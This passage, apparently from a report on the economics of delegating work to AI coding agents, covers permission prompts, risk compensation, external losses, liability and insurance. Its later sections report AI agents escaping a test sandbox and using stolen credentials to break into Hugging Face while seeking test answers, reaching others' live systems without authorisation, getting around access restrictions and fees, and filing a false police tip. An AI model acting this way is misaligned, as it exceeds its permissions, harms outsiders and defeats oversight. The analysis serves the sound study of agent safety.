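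The higher rate of interruptions only weakly supports this, because the users who interrupt may not be the ones who auto-approve. For example, if experienced users auto-approve 40% of their turns, interrupt 5% of those (the same rate as beginners), and interrupt 11.7% of their other turns, their overall rate is 9%. The people who had turned off the prompts would then be watching no more closely than beginners who still had them.

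Watching also works only if the user is present and quick enough. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, which many people could follow, but the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes three months earlier. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found that over 80% of long-running turns involved little supervision. Even an attentive user might not have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

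A better defence of experienced users is that most prompts deserve approval. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, and many of those would have been things the user wanted, like sending an email to a customer. Agents have also been improving, so users who check them less often may be responding reasonably to what they have learned. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

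Whether prompts are worth keeping depends on how often they contain something dangerous and how often the user notices. Suppose each prompt takes a minute of an engineer's time, worth $1.67 at $100 an hour, and a dangerous command would cost the firm $20,000. If the engineer catches every dangerous command, the prompts pay for themselves as long as more than one in 12,000 is dangerous. If the engineer catches 13.6%, more than about one in 1,600 must be dangerous, and at 5%, more than one in 600.

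A user who has stopped reading prompts therefore loses fairly little protection by turning them off, and may save a lot of time. The rise in auto-approve is less alarming than it looks, because some of it replaces a check that wasn't working. But this also makes the high approval rate more worrying, since a firm may believe that a person is reviewing its agent's commands when that person is approving them without reading.

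### Where the charge holds

Sensible learning would produce both the rise in auto-approve and the 97% approval rate, so neither shows that users are normalizing deviance. The criticism is much stronger when users leave broad permissions in place after the reason for granting them has passed, or when they treat a clean record as proof that an agent is safe without knowing how many dangerous commands it has proposed.

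Normalization of deviance is probably strongest inside firms, where Vaughan's organisational causes can also operate. Among the Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users shipped about 25% more code changes. More productive users may have adopted it first, but a manager who believes the figure has a reason not to ask for slower checks. Anthropic also says that Gusto, one of its customers, adopted auto mode because prompts were wearing engineers down and pushing them towards bypassing the checks entirely. A manager who sees only the finished code would not know this was happening. NASA's senior officials were in a similar position when they received a one-page summary of the O-ring problem, which staff at lower levels had covered in 18 pages.

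Firms that tighten their rules after a failure may not keep them tight. After *Challenger*, NASA replaced managers, rewrote its procedures and set up a new safety office, although the office never got the authority the commission had wanted for it. Over the years, budget cuts and political decisions undid some of the improvements. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had been hitting the shuttle for years, and engineers had come to accept it as they had the burnt rings. Nobody seems to have measured whether agent users' precautions fade like this after a costly failure. Researchers could use records of users' settings to compare the permissions in place just before a failure with those a month and a year later.

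Users can guard against drift by deciding in advance what would make them tighten a permission as well as loosen it. For example, a firm could let an agent change a test database without approval after 200 tasks with no unrequested deletions, and withdraw that permission after the first such deletion, even if it did no damage. The firm should also give every exception an expiry date and count lapses against the original rule. If the rule was "no unrequested deletions" and the agent made three last month, the firm should record three lapses, even if the agent made four the month before and someone restored all the files.

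## Risk compensation: whether safeguards invite more delegation

A user who has lost a database may set up a backup, a sandbox or an automated check before delegating again. Each safeguard makes the next task less dangerous, but it may also encourage the user to hand over more tasks, give the agent more access or review its work less often. Taking more risk because a safeguard has reduced the danger is called risk compensation. It can offset some, and in principle all, of the added safety.

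Moral hazard, unlike risk compensation, means taking more risk because somebody else will bear part of the loss. A developer who turns off permission prompts because she has a tested backup is responding to a real fall in her own risk. If she turns them off because her customers would bear the loss of any data, that is moral hazard, and she might do it even without a backup.

Risk compensation requires only that users take somewhat more risk once a safeguard is in place. Risk homeostasis, which the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed in 1982, is the much stronger claim that people have a fixed target level of risk and adjust their driving to match it. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) describes this as taking the argument to an extreme. If risk homeostasis were true of agent use, a backup that halved the expected loss per task would lead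 users to delegate twice as many tasks, and their total losses would never fall.

### A model of how much to delegate

Let a be the amount of autonomy a user gives an agent, and s the expected loss from each unit of it. Suppose the autonomy is worth 10a − a²/2 to the user, in hundreds of dollars a month. The squared term makes each extra unit worth less than the one before, since people tend to hand over the most suitable jobs first. The user chooses a to maximise

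10a − a²/2 − sa.

One more unit of autonomy brings in 10 − a and costs s, so the user stops where the two are equal, at a = 10 − s. The total expected loss is then s(10 − s). Better safeguards lower s:

| Expected loss per unit (s) | Autonomy chosen (a) | Total expected loss | Total expected loss if autonomy had stayed the same | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 16 | – | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 8 | 18 |
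| 2 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 32 |

When s falls from 8 to 4, the user triples the agent's autonomy, and the expected loss rises from 16 to 24. When s falls from 4 to 2, the user increases autonomy by only a third, and the expected loss falls to 16. It would have fallen to 12 if the user had left autonomy unchanged, so compensation cancels a third of the possible reduction.

The user is better off each time because the extra autonomy is worth more than any losses it adds. A firm that has more agent accidents after buying a good sandbox may therefore have made a good purchase, if it bears all the losses itself.

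The expected loss is highest at s = 5. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* compares this kind of behaviour to the law of demand. People buy more of something when its price falls, but they spend more on it in total only if demand responds strongly enough. In the model, s plays the role of price and autonomy is the good, and demand responds that strongly only when s is above 5. A safeguard is therefore most likely to increase losses where agents had been so risky that people hardly used them, as when a bank first gives an agent access to its payment system.

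The model also assumes that the user knows s. Suppose the user believes that a new backup has cut s from 8 to 2, but the backup doesn't work. The user raises autonomy from 2 to 8, so the expected loss rises from 16 to 64 and the net benefit falls from 2 to −16. A trusted safeguard that fails can thus be much worse than none. Crane had thought his company was protected, and Grigorev's automatic snapshots disappeared along with his database.

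### Seat belts and other safety devices

Most of the evidence on risk compensation comes from cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied US rules from the late 1960s that required seat belts, padded instrument panels and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without these devices. Peltzman found that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians and motorcyclists were killed, so total deaths did not fall. He tentatively suggested that drivers who felt safer drove more aggressively.

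In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview in Chicago Booth Review, Peltzman no longer defends the details of his study. He calls it "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. But he still maintains that safety rules always provoke some offsetting behaviour, and that his critics disagree only about how much.

Later estimates varied. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset, but the devices' protection appeared to "swamp" it. *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) estimated a substantial offset, though imprecisely.

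Cohen and Einav used data on seat belt use in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997 to test whether belts make people drive less carefully. If they do, deaths outside cars should rise, because a belt can't protect a pedestrian. In the raw data, places where more people wore belts had more deaths both inside and outside cars. But people also have more reason to buckle up where the roads are dangerous, so Cohen and Einav looked only at changes in belt use caused by new seat belt laws. Measured this way, each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside cars.

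That result doesn't rule out a moderate offset. In the same version of the analysis, about 13 more people died outside cars for every 100 lives saved inside them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 13 fewer deaths to 40 more. Another version suggests a small fall in deaths outside cars.

Seat belts also saved fewer lives than the government expected. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with an official estimate of 5,536. More careless driving might explain some of the gap, since extra crashes endanger drivers too, but it should also have killed more pedestrians.

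Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%, and most of the estimates again showed no effect on people outside. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of four estimates showed more deaths outside cars after states moved from a weaker law to a stricter one, as risk compensation would predict.

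Riskier behavior does sometimes seem to cancel out a safety gain completely. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One racing, estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left driver casualties unchanged on average. In NASCAR, according to research that Econlib quotes, a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries but increased accidents per race. Racing drivers have an unusually strong reason to respond to extra safety by driving faster.

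There is also some evidence of large offsets on ordinary roads. According to *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, most earlier tests had found some offsetting behaviour. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, cite their 2006 work with Fred Mannering, in which riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefit of early airbags and antilock brakes.

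Outside motoring, the evidence is weaker. *Risk compensation in times of COVID-19* (2024), a review of whether people who wore masks kept less distance, found the evidence inconclusive. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* notes that past studies found no link between wearing a helmet and riding dangerously. In one result, people who committed more traffic violations wore helmets less often, the opposite of what risk compensation would predict.

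When people respond to a safeguard by taking more risks, they usually offset only part of its benefit, and the offset is often too small to detect. For seat belts, riskier driving plausibly offsets between zero and about 40% of the lives saved, and the evidence fits the lower half of that range better. A safeguard normally still reduces total harm after people have adjusted to it.

However, agents may leave more room for risk compensation than cars do. A driver with a seat belt can go a little faster, but the commute stays the same length and the police still enforce the speed limit. A user with a new backup can go from one agent to twenty, or from a test copy to the live database, by changing a few settings. Users also gain something from nearly every extra task they delegate, so their incentives are closer to a racing driver's than a commuter's.

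### Backups and sandboxes

Designers, like users, can respond to a safeguard by taking more risk. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) considers multi-agent systems in which the software can undo a failed series of steps. It argues that if undoing mistakes is easy and reliable, designers may let agents guess and fail more often, and nobody will notice because the software cleans up the failures. The paper provides no measurements to support this. It proposes lowering an agent's reputation score each time the software has to undo that agent's work.

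Another weakness of a backup is that it protects against only some of the losses that autonomy brings. Suppose s is 4, of which 3 comes from deletions and 1 from leaked information. A user who chooses 6 units of autonomy expects to lose 18 to deletions and 6 to leaks. A backup cuts the deletion part from 3 to 1, so s falls to 2 and the user raises autonomy to 8. Expected losses from deletions fall to 8, but losses from leaks rise from 6 to 8, because the agent now does more and the backup can't undo a leak. The people whose information is in the leaked files are in much the same position as the pedestrians in Peltzman's study. The user can avoid this by expanding the agent's autonomy only where the backup helps, for example by letting it edit more files but not read more email.

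Sandboxes are largely meant to let users take more risks, because an agent inside one has little to destroy. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55.1% said they were more likely to do so when safeguards limited risky actions. Three interviewees said they paid less attention when the agent was in a controlled environment.

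Approving everything in a sandbox is sensible as long as the sandbox is closed. It becomes dangerous if somebody has left a working login key inside, or if users carry the habit into their work on live systems. Some people compensate very little. One interviewee keeps backups and uses version control, but still questions deletions an agent proposes and prefers to carry out justified ones by hand.

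Developers also say they would give agents more freedom if they had better safeguards. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents what would make them grant more autonomy. Of the 175 who gave usable answers, 59% asked for agents whose actions were easier to limit, observe or reverse. One developer said they would be comfortable giving an agent "broad freedom" if it were hard for the agent to cause "a large, silent failure".

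The same developers' reported behavior doesn't show this pattern. Wu and colleagues compared the autonomy people gave agents in 11 kinds of work with the safeguards they used. None of the 110 combinations showed a statistically significant link, though strong compensation should have led people with more safeguards to give agents more autonomy. But cautious people may use many safeguards and grant little autonomy, which could hide the effect. The survey also collected all its data at one time, so it can't show what anyone did after adding a safeguard.

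The survey suggests that developers respond to danger less than the model assumes. The kind of work explained only 2.1% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. Developers seem to give agents a habitual level of autonomy on most jobs. Those who knew about dangers weren't more careful either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after adjusting for how much and how long people had used agents. If users barely respond to how dangerous delegation is, making it safer may not change their behaviour much, and they would keep most of the safeguard's benefit.

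The opening cases give mixed evidence of risk compensation. Lemkin went from one app to more than ten after Replit separated test data from live data, which fits risk compensation, but the agents were also improving over those months. Grigorev added backups and stopped letting the agent run Terraform at the same time. His failure had probably raised his estimate of s by more than the backups lowered it, so he gave the agent less autonomy even though he was better protected.

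### Automated approval in real use

Anthropic promotes auto mode, a safeguard in Claude Code, partly as a way to delegate more. The company says auto mode makes it more practical to leave an agent running for hours on a large task, and that Nuro, a customer, uses it for research agents that work overnight. Adopters shipped 25% more code changes, but that figure doesn't show how much of the increase may come from waiting less for approvals and how much from giving the agent work that users would otherwise have kept for themselves.

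Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm (7 or more out of 10) that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, though all the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

A lower rate per flagged session doesn't settle whether total harm fell. The number of flagged sessions with serious harm is

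sessions × share flagged × share of flagged sessions with serious harm,

and Anthropic reports only the last of these. Suppose a group of users runs 100,000 sessions with manual approval, and the safety systems flag 2% of them. Serious harm then occurs in 126 of the flagged sessions (2,000 × 6.3%). The users switch to auto mode and run 25% more sessions. If the systems still flag 2%, the number with serious harm falls to 60 (2,500 × 2.4%). But if the users also take on riskier work and the systems flag 4.2%, the number is back to 126.

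Car safety research has the same problem. Maheshri and Winston criticise studies based on police accident reports because the reports leave out every trip that ended safely. The reports can show whether belted drivers are less likely to die in a crash, but not whether belts make crashes more common. Similarly, flagged sessions can't show whether auto mode changes how often users get into trouble.

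Extra flags could even explain the lower rate. If the safety systems flag sessions in which auto mode has just blocked a dangerous command, those sessions add to the flagged total without adding any harm. Anthropic doesn't say what triggers a flag. Longer sessions, however, make the result more impressive, because an agent that works for hours has more chances to do damage.

Auto mode was optional at the time, so the people who chose it may also differ from those who didn't. They may have been more experienced, or working on code that was easier to restore. They may equally have been less cautious, in which case the comparison understates the benefit. af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2024), in *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control*, similarly point out that studies of this device, which helps drivers keep control of a skidding car, haven't considered that certain kinds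 of drivers may choose it or that drivers may adapt to it over time. Differences between people who choose a safeguard and those who don't can be large enough to reverse a result, as they did in the raw data on seat belts.

Risk compensation would have to be very large to cancel the benefit of auto mode, which blocks dangerous commands much more reliably than the average user. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people let through 86% of the dangerous ones and auto mode let through 11%. At those rates, an agent under auto mode would have to propose nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for the same number to get through. Auto mode therefore probably reduces total harm for most users, although the production figures can't confirm this.

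### The missing experiment

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given some users a safeguard, withheld it from others and measured how much each group then delegated. The surveys by Salerno, Wu and their colleagues show what people say they do, and Anthropic's figures compare people who chose their own settings.

The closest experiment is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. People who set their own rules blocked a smaller share of the actions that went beyond the task than people who approved each action, a difference of 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1).

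These users chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. They may have judged those actions badly, or having rules in place may have made them feel protected, which would fit risk compensation. But all participants saw the same 18 actions, so none of them could respond to a safeguard by delegating more.

A trial could measure compensation directly by randomly assigning users to three groups. A control group would get no new safeguard. An informed group would get one, such as a tested backup that restores any deleted file, and be told about it. A silent group would get the same backup without being told. The silent group can't respond to a backup it doesn't know about, so the difference in losses between it and the control group would show the backup's benefit when behaviour stays the same. The difference between the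 informed and silent groups would show how much of that benefit compensation cancels. If the backup cut s from 4 to 2 in the earlier model, expected losses would be 24 in the control group, 12 in the silent group and 16 in the informed group.

The researchers should count losses per user per month, because a rate per task or session would miss the effect of delegating more. They should also record the number of tasks, the access each agent has and the time between checks, and separate losses that the backup covers from those it doesn't. Costly failures are rare, so the trial would have to be large. If users delegate 200 tasks a month and one task in 1,000 goes badly wrong, detecting a 25% fall in failures would take about 1,100 users per group for a month (at 80% power). Detecting changes in autonomy should take far fewer people. The trial should still run for several months, since users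 may not rely on a safeguard until they get used to it.

Companies that make agents could learn about risk compensation without a new trial. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to turn it on. Anthropic could compare how total harm and delegation changed in Team and Enterprise accounts after that date, including the accounts that switched back to manual approval. Most users didn't choose when the default changed, so the change would serve the same purpose as the seat belt laws did for Cohen and Einav.

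## Who bears the loss when an agent fails

So far, the case for continuing to delegate has rested mostly on the user's own gains and losses. But an agent can also harm people who had no say in the decision to use it. If users ignore those losses, they can keep delegating because it benefits them, even when it does more harm than good overall.

Suppose a firm gains $50,000 a year from delegating to agents, and their failures cost the firm an average of $10,000 a year and other people $60,000. The firm comes out $40,000 ahead, so it keeps delegating. But the losses total $70,000, so society is $20,000 a year worse off.

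The $60,000 is an external loss, the part of a loss that falls on people who did not choose to delegate. Counting external losses can change whether delegation is worthwhile overall. The software firm from the earlier examples gained an average of $67 per task by continuing to delegate, at its estimated failure rate of 0.17%. If each failure also cost its customers $60,000, the break-even failure rate would fall from 0.5% for the firm alone to 0.125% for the firm and its customers combined, and together they would lose an average of $33 per task.

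A firm that has to pay for the harm its agents cause may still delegate to them. Suppose the firm that gains $50,000 could buy a safeguard for $12,000 a year that halves both its own losses and those it causes others. The safeguard would reduce total losses by $35,000, but only $5,000 of that would go to the firm, so it wouldn't buy it. If the firm had to cover all the harm, it would buy the safeguard and keep delegating, and society would be $3,000 better off than without agents. The firm would also buy the safeguard if it had to cover only part of the external loss, as long as its share was more than about 23%. At that share, the safeguard would save the firm $5,000 of its own losses and about $7,000 of the external loss it has to cover, which roughly equals the safeguard's price.

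The firm in the example shows moral hazard because it skips a safeguard that it would buy if it bore the whole loss. If a firm would delegate the same way even when bearing the whole loss, the losses it imposes on others don't come from moral hazard.

### Who paid in recent cases

When Cursor's agent deleted PocketOS's data, car rental firms had to deal with customers whose bookings had vanished. As PocketOS's customers, the firms could at least complain, ask for compensation or switch suppliers, though they had not chosen its coding agent. PocketOS had a strong reason to avoid losing their data, and nothing in Crane's account suggests that he took the risk because his customers would share it.

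Third parties have less influence over an agent than the people who choose to run it, but they can still bear the loss when it fails. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the AI got out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. The models were looking for the answers to an internal test, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). OpenAI stood to benefit from the testing, but Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in without having agreed to any of it.

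Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. One went unnoticed for months. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic and its partner shared responsibility for containing the test, but outsiders bore the consequences when containment failed.

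Smaller losses can be harder to see. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described several kinds of unintended action by Claude on real websites. In some cases Claude submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, and in others it got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That may be true of each one, but the owner of the data still loses something when an agent avoids a fee.

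One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 indicated on a police site that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages at the time. The site's records showed the tip marked as spam, and it never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them almost 12 weeks later.

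People who don't know that an agent has harmed them can't complain or claim compensation, and the user may not find out either. A user whose own database disappears usually notices soon and can raise their estimate of the risk, but they may never hear about a false report or a file that the agent copied from a stranger. Losses to other people are therefore easier to overlook, even for a user who would care about them.

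These incidents involved AI developers testing or using their own models, so we can't infer from them how often an ordinary user's agent harms outsiders. Incident and lawsuit records don't settle this yet either. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which firms that only use AI rarely appear. That may be because such firms do little harm to others, or because their victims can't trace the harm to an agent or don't think it's worth suing over.

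### Managers, engineers and customers

The gains and losses from delegation can also fall on different people within a firm. A manager may get credit for releasing software faster, while an engineer has to answer for the resulting outage and customers wait for the service to come back.

Amazon's outages show how hard it can be to establish who was responsible. Nolan reports that the company held a "deep dive" meeting in March 2026 after a series of failures on its website and app. Internal documents had named AI-assisted changes as one factor in a trend of incidents, but someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting, according to CNBC. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the underlying problem was a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far. It also blamed user error for an outage at its cloud service the previous December. The Financial Times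 had reported that this outage followed changes that engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to make.

Amazon's explanation of "user error" directs attention to the person who ran the agent, and away from whoever decided how much engineers should use it and how much time they should have for review. The explanation may still be correct, since an engineer can make a mistake in what they let an agent do. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people now rely on AI so heavily that they stop reviewing code altogether. Nolan blames part of the problem on executives who fear missing out on the productivity gains that AI companies describe, and says that firms have pushed engineers to produce more code with AI, often without proper oversight. Firms that apply this pressure reward engineers for skipping reviews as long as nothing breaks.

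The rewards are also easier to measure than the damage. David Loker of CodeRabbit, a code review company, told Nolan that firms can easily measure an increase in output but struggle to tell what it causes later. A manager's monthly figures may include the extra features but not the hours another team spent repairing them.

Some of those hours fall on senior engineers. In a July 2025 survey by Fastly, a cloud company, nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers. A London engineer told Nolan that lower-paid staff used AI to produce poor code, which better-paid colleagues then had to fix. An agent might save a junior developer three hours, worth $150, on a change that a senior engineer in another team later spends two hours, worth $200, repairing. The firm would lose $50 overall, but the junior's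 manager would see a gain of $150.

The firm's owners have good reason to hold teams and managers responsible for failures, because the owners receive the gain and pay for the repair. They could charge repair time to the team that released the faulty code, or judge managers on outages as well as speed. It is harder to make the firm bear its customers' losses. If an outage delays a million shoppers by ten minutes each, they lose about 167,000 hours in total. The retailer loses some sales but does not pay for the shoppers' lost time.

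Nolan's evidence comes largely from anonymous engineers and companies with products to sell, and the Fastly survey predates current agents. This evidence shows that these conflicts exist, but not how common they are.

### Competitive pressure

A firm that would like to check its agents' work more carefully may fear losing customers to a faster rival. Game theory can show when this fear traps both firms. Suppose two firms each choose between a careful policy, under which people review what agents do, and a fast one with few checks. If both are careful, each makes a profit of $100,000 a year. Going fast has three effects:

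- It saves the firm $20,000 in labour (g).
- It adds $30,000 to the firm's own expected losses from failures (c).
- It takes $40,000 of business from a careful rival (s), but none from a fast one.

The yearly profits, in thousands of dollars, are then:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is careful** | Firm 100, rival 100 | Firm 60, rival 130 |
| **Firm is fast** | Firm 130, rival 60 | Firm 90, rival 90 |

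The firm makes more by going fast, whether the rival is careful ($130,000 rather than $100,000) or fast ($90,000 rather than $60,000). The rival faces the same choice, so both go fast and each makes $90,000, although each would have made $100,000 if both had stayed careful.

This result requires the extra losses to be larger than the labour saving, but smaller than the labour saving and the captured business combined:

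g < c < g + s.

In the example, c is 30, which is between 20 and 60. If c were below 20, both firms would gain from going fast, so they would not be trapped, though outsiders might still suffer. If c were above 60, neither firm would go fast. These figures leave out losses to outsiders, so the firms can harm themselves by going fast even when nobody else gets hurt.

The evidence for g is reasonable, since agents now seem to save many users time, though less than the users think. Nobody seems to have measured s. It may be small, because Chen and Stratton found that agents increased coding more than finished software, and customers buy only the latter. It could be negative if outages drive customers to a more careful rival. No good estimate of c exists either, for the same reasons that costly failures are hard to count.

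However, firms act on what they believe s to be. If s is 5 but both firms believe it is 40, both will go fast, even though each would do better by staying careful whatever the other did (20 + 5 is less than 30). The executives in Nolan's account, who fear missing out on gains at other companies, could be making this mistake. If so, better information about what customers value would help more than an agreement between rivals.

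Firms sometimes become more cautious about removing checks. VentureBeat's surveys found them less willing to drop human review in August 2026 than in July. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work after their agents took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic also repeated its call for the whole industry to pace its development of the most advanced models. In the game, a firm that preferred caution only if its rivals were cautious too would make the same call. But a company could also make it to slow its rivals, so the call is weak evidence of how much business a firm would lose by pausing.

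### Contracts and liability

A contract can let the firm that delegates recover some of its loss from its supplier. A car rental company could require its software supplier to keep tested backups, disclose which agents can reach live data, and pay for bookings lost in an outage. But suppliers commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees. If the rental company pays $6,000 a year and loses $40,000 in bookings, such a cap limits its recovery to 15% of the loss. In the opening example, that would be too little to make the firm buy the safeguard. Contracts also don't protect outsiders, such as the Philadelphia police.

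Liability law can protect strangers, but its effect depends partly on the standard a court applies. Under negligence, a firm pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Suppose a court treats the $12,000 safeguard as reasonable care. Under negligence, the firm buys it and owes nothing for the $30,000 of external loss that remains. If its yearly gain from agents were $45,000 instead of $50,000, it would still make $28,000, though society would lose $2,000. Under strict liability, the firm would owe the $30,000, lose $2,000 itself, and stop using agents. But strict liability gives other people less reason to protect themselves, for example by printing out the next day's bookings.

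The law on who bears the loss when an agent fails is unsettled. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that clearer civil liability might help with failures in testing, but that the larger question is who is responsible for agents that businesses release into general use. He thinks it should be the people who create them and set them tasks. That doesn't settle how to divide the blame when several parties contributed, as the user, the agent's maker, the model's developer and the hosting company all did in the PocketOS case.

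US states are applying older legal ideas to AI. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 on grounds including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That case concerns a chatbot, so even a clear ruling might not show how courts will treat a firm whose agent deletes a customer's records. In Europe, the Product Liability Directive adopted in 2024 covers software and makes producers strictly liable for some damage, including destroyed data. But only individuals can claim compensation, and not for data they use professionally, so the directive wouldn't help a rental company.

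Higher liability may not make the models much safer. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that AI developers already have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to stop their models from taking unauthorised routes to a goal, and still can't. But liability could change how people use the models. Martin sees a lack of monitoring as the common failure in the summer's incidents, and companies can add monitoring without waiting for a better model.

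### Insurance and its exclusions

Insurance can make whoever decides on safeguards pay for the expected loss in advance, through the premium. Suppose the law made the firm in the opening example pay for all the harm, and an insurer charged it $70,000 a year for full cover, or $35,000 with the safeguard. The firm would buy the safeguard, because spending $12,000 on it would save $35,000 in premiums. But if the insurer couldn't tell which firms had the safeguard and charged them all the same, buying it would cost the firm money without lowering its premium, and insurance would create moral hazard.

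For years, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses by default because they didn't exclude them. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). But in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most US general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. The second excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a firm's products and completed work.

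Lyons says the insurers are cautious because they have little history of AI losses on which to base prices, and because one AI error can produce thousands of identical claims. For example, a badly calibrated inspection system might pass a whole run of defective goods.

The broadest exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, defined as a trained model that can create content or responses, including code. That seems to include a coding agent, but it is unclear when a loss arises out of one. Grigorev's agent proposed the command that deleted his platform, and he approved it. If a customer had sued him, an insurer could have argued that the loss arose out of AI, and he could have argued that it arose out of his own mistake.

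General liability cover may matter little for deleted databases anyway, because the standard US policy doesn't count electronic data as tangible property. Cyber and professional liability policies are more relevant. But *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through professional policies too, and that most of brokers' clients haven't checked their cover. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the market has no clear standard and that policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputes over cyber, professional and third-party claims. The head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, fears that broad exclusions would cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

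It is too early to tell how many firms have lost cover. A lawyer told Jergler that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators to approve the new exclusions, but that it may not be clear how often insurers use them until customers renew their policies.

An insurance exclusion makes a firm more careful only if the firm knows about it and could afford to pay a claim. Suppose a firm with $100,000 in assets and no insurance for the loss causes $1 million of damage to other people. It can pay at most $100,000, so the victims bear the other $900,000, which an insurer might otherwise have paid. An exclusion can therefore move a small firm's losses onto its victims and give the firm only a limited reason to be more careful.

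### When an outside body acts

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and that the break-in was one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

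California's suit against OpenAI is partly about losses that fall on the public. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argues that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. Boone reports that Attorney General Bonta wants the court to declare the company a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up profits from the risky practices.

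Taking away a company's profits is different from charging it for the harm it caused. If the firm in the opening example had to forfeit its $40,000 gain, it would have no reason to go on as before, even though the forfeit is less than the $60,000 of harm it caused others. But this works only if the firm expects to get caught. If it thinks it has an even chance of keeping the money, it still expects to gain $20,000.

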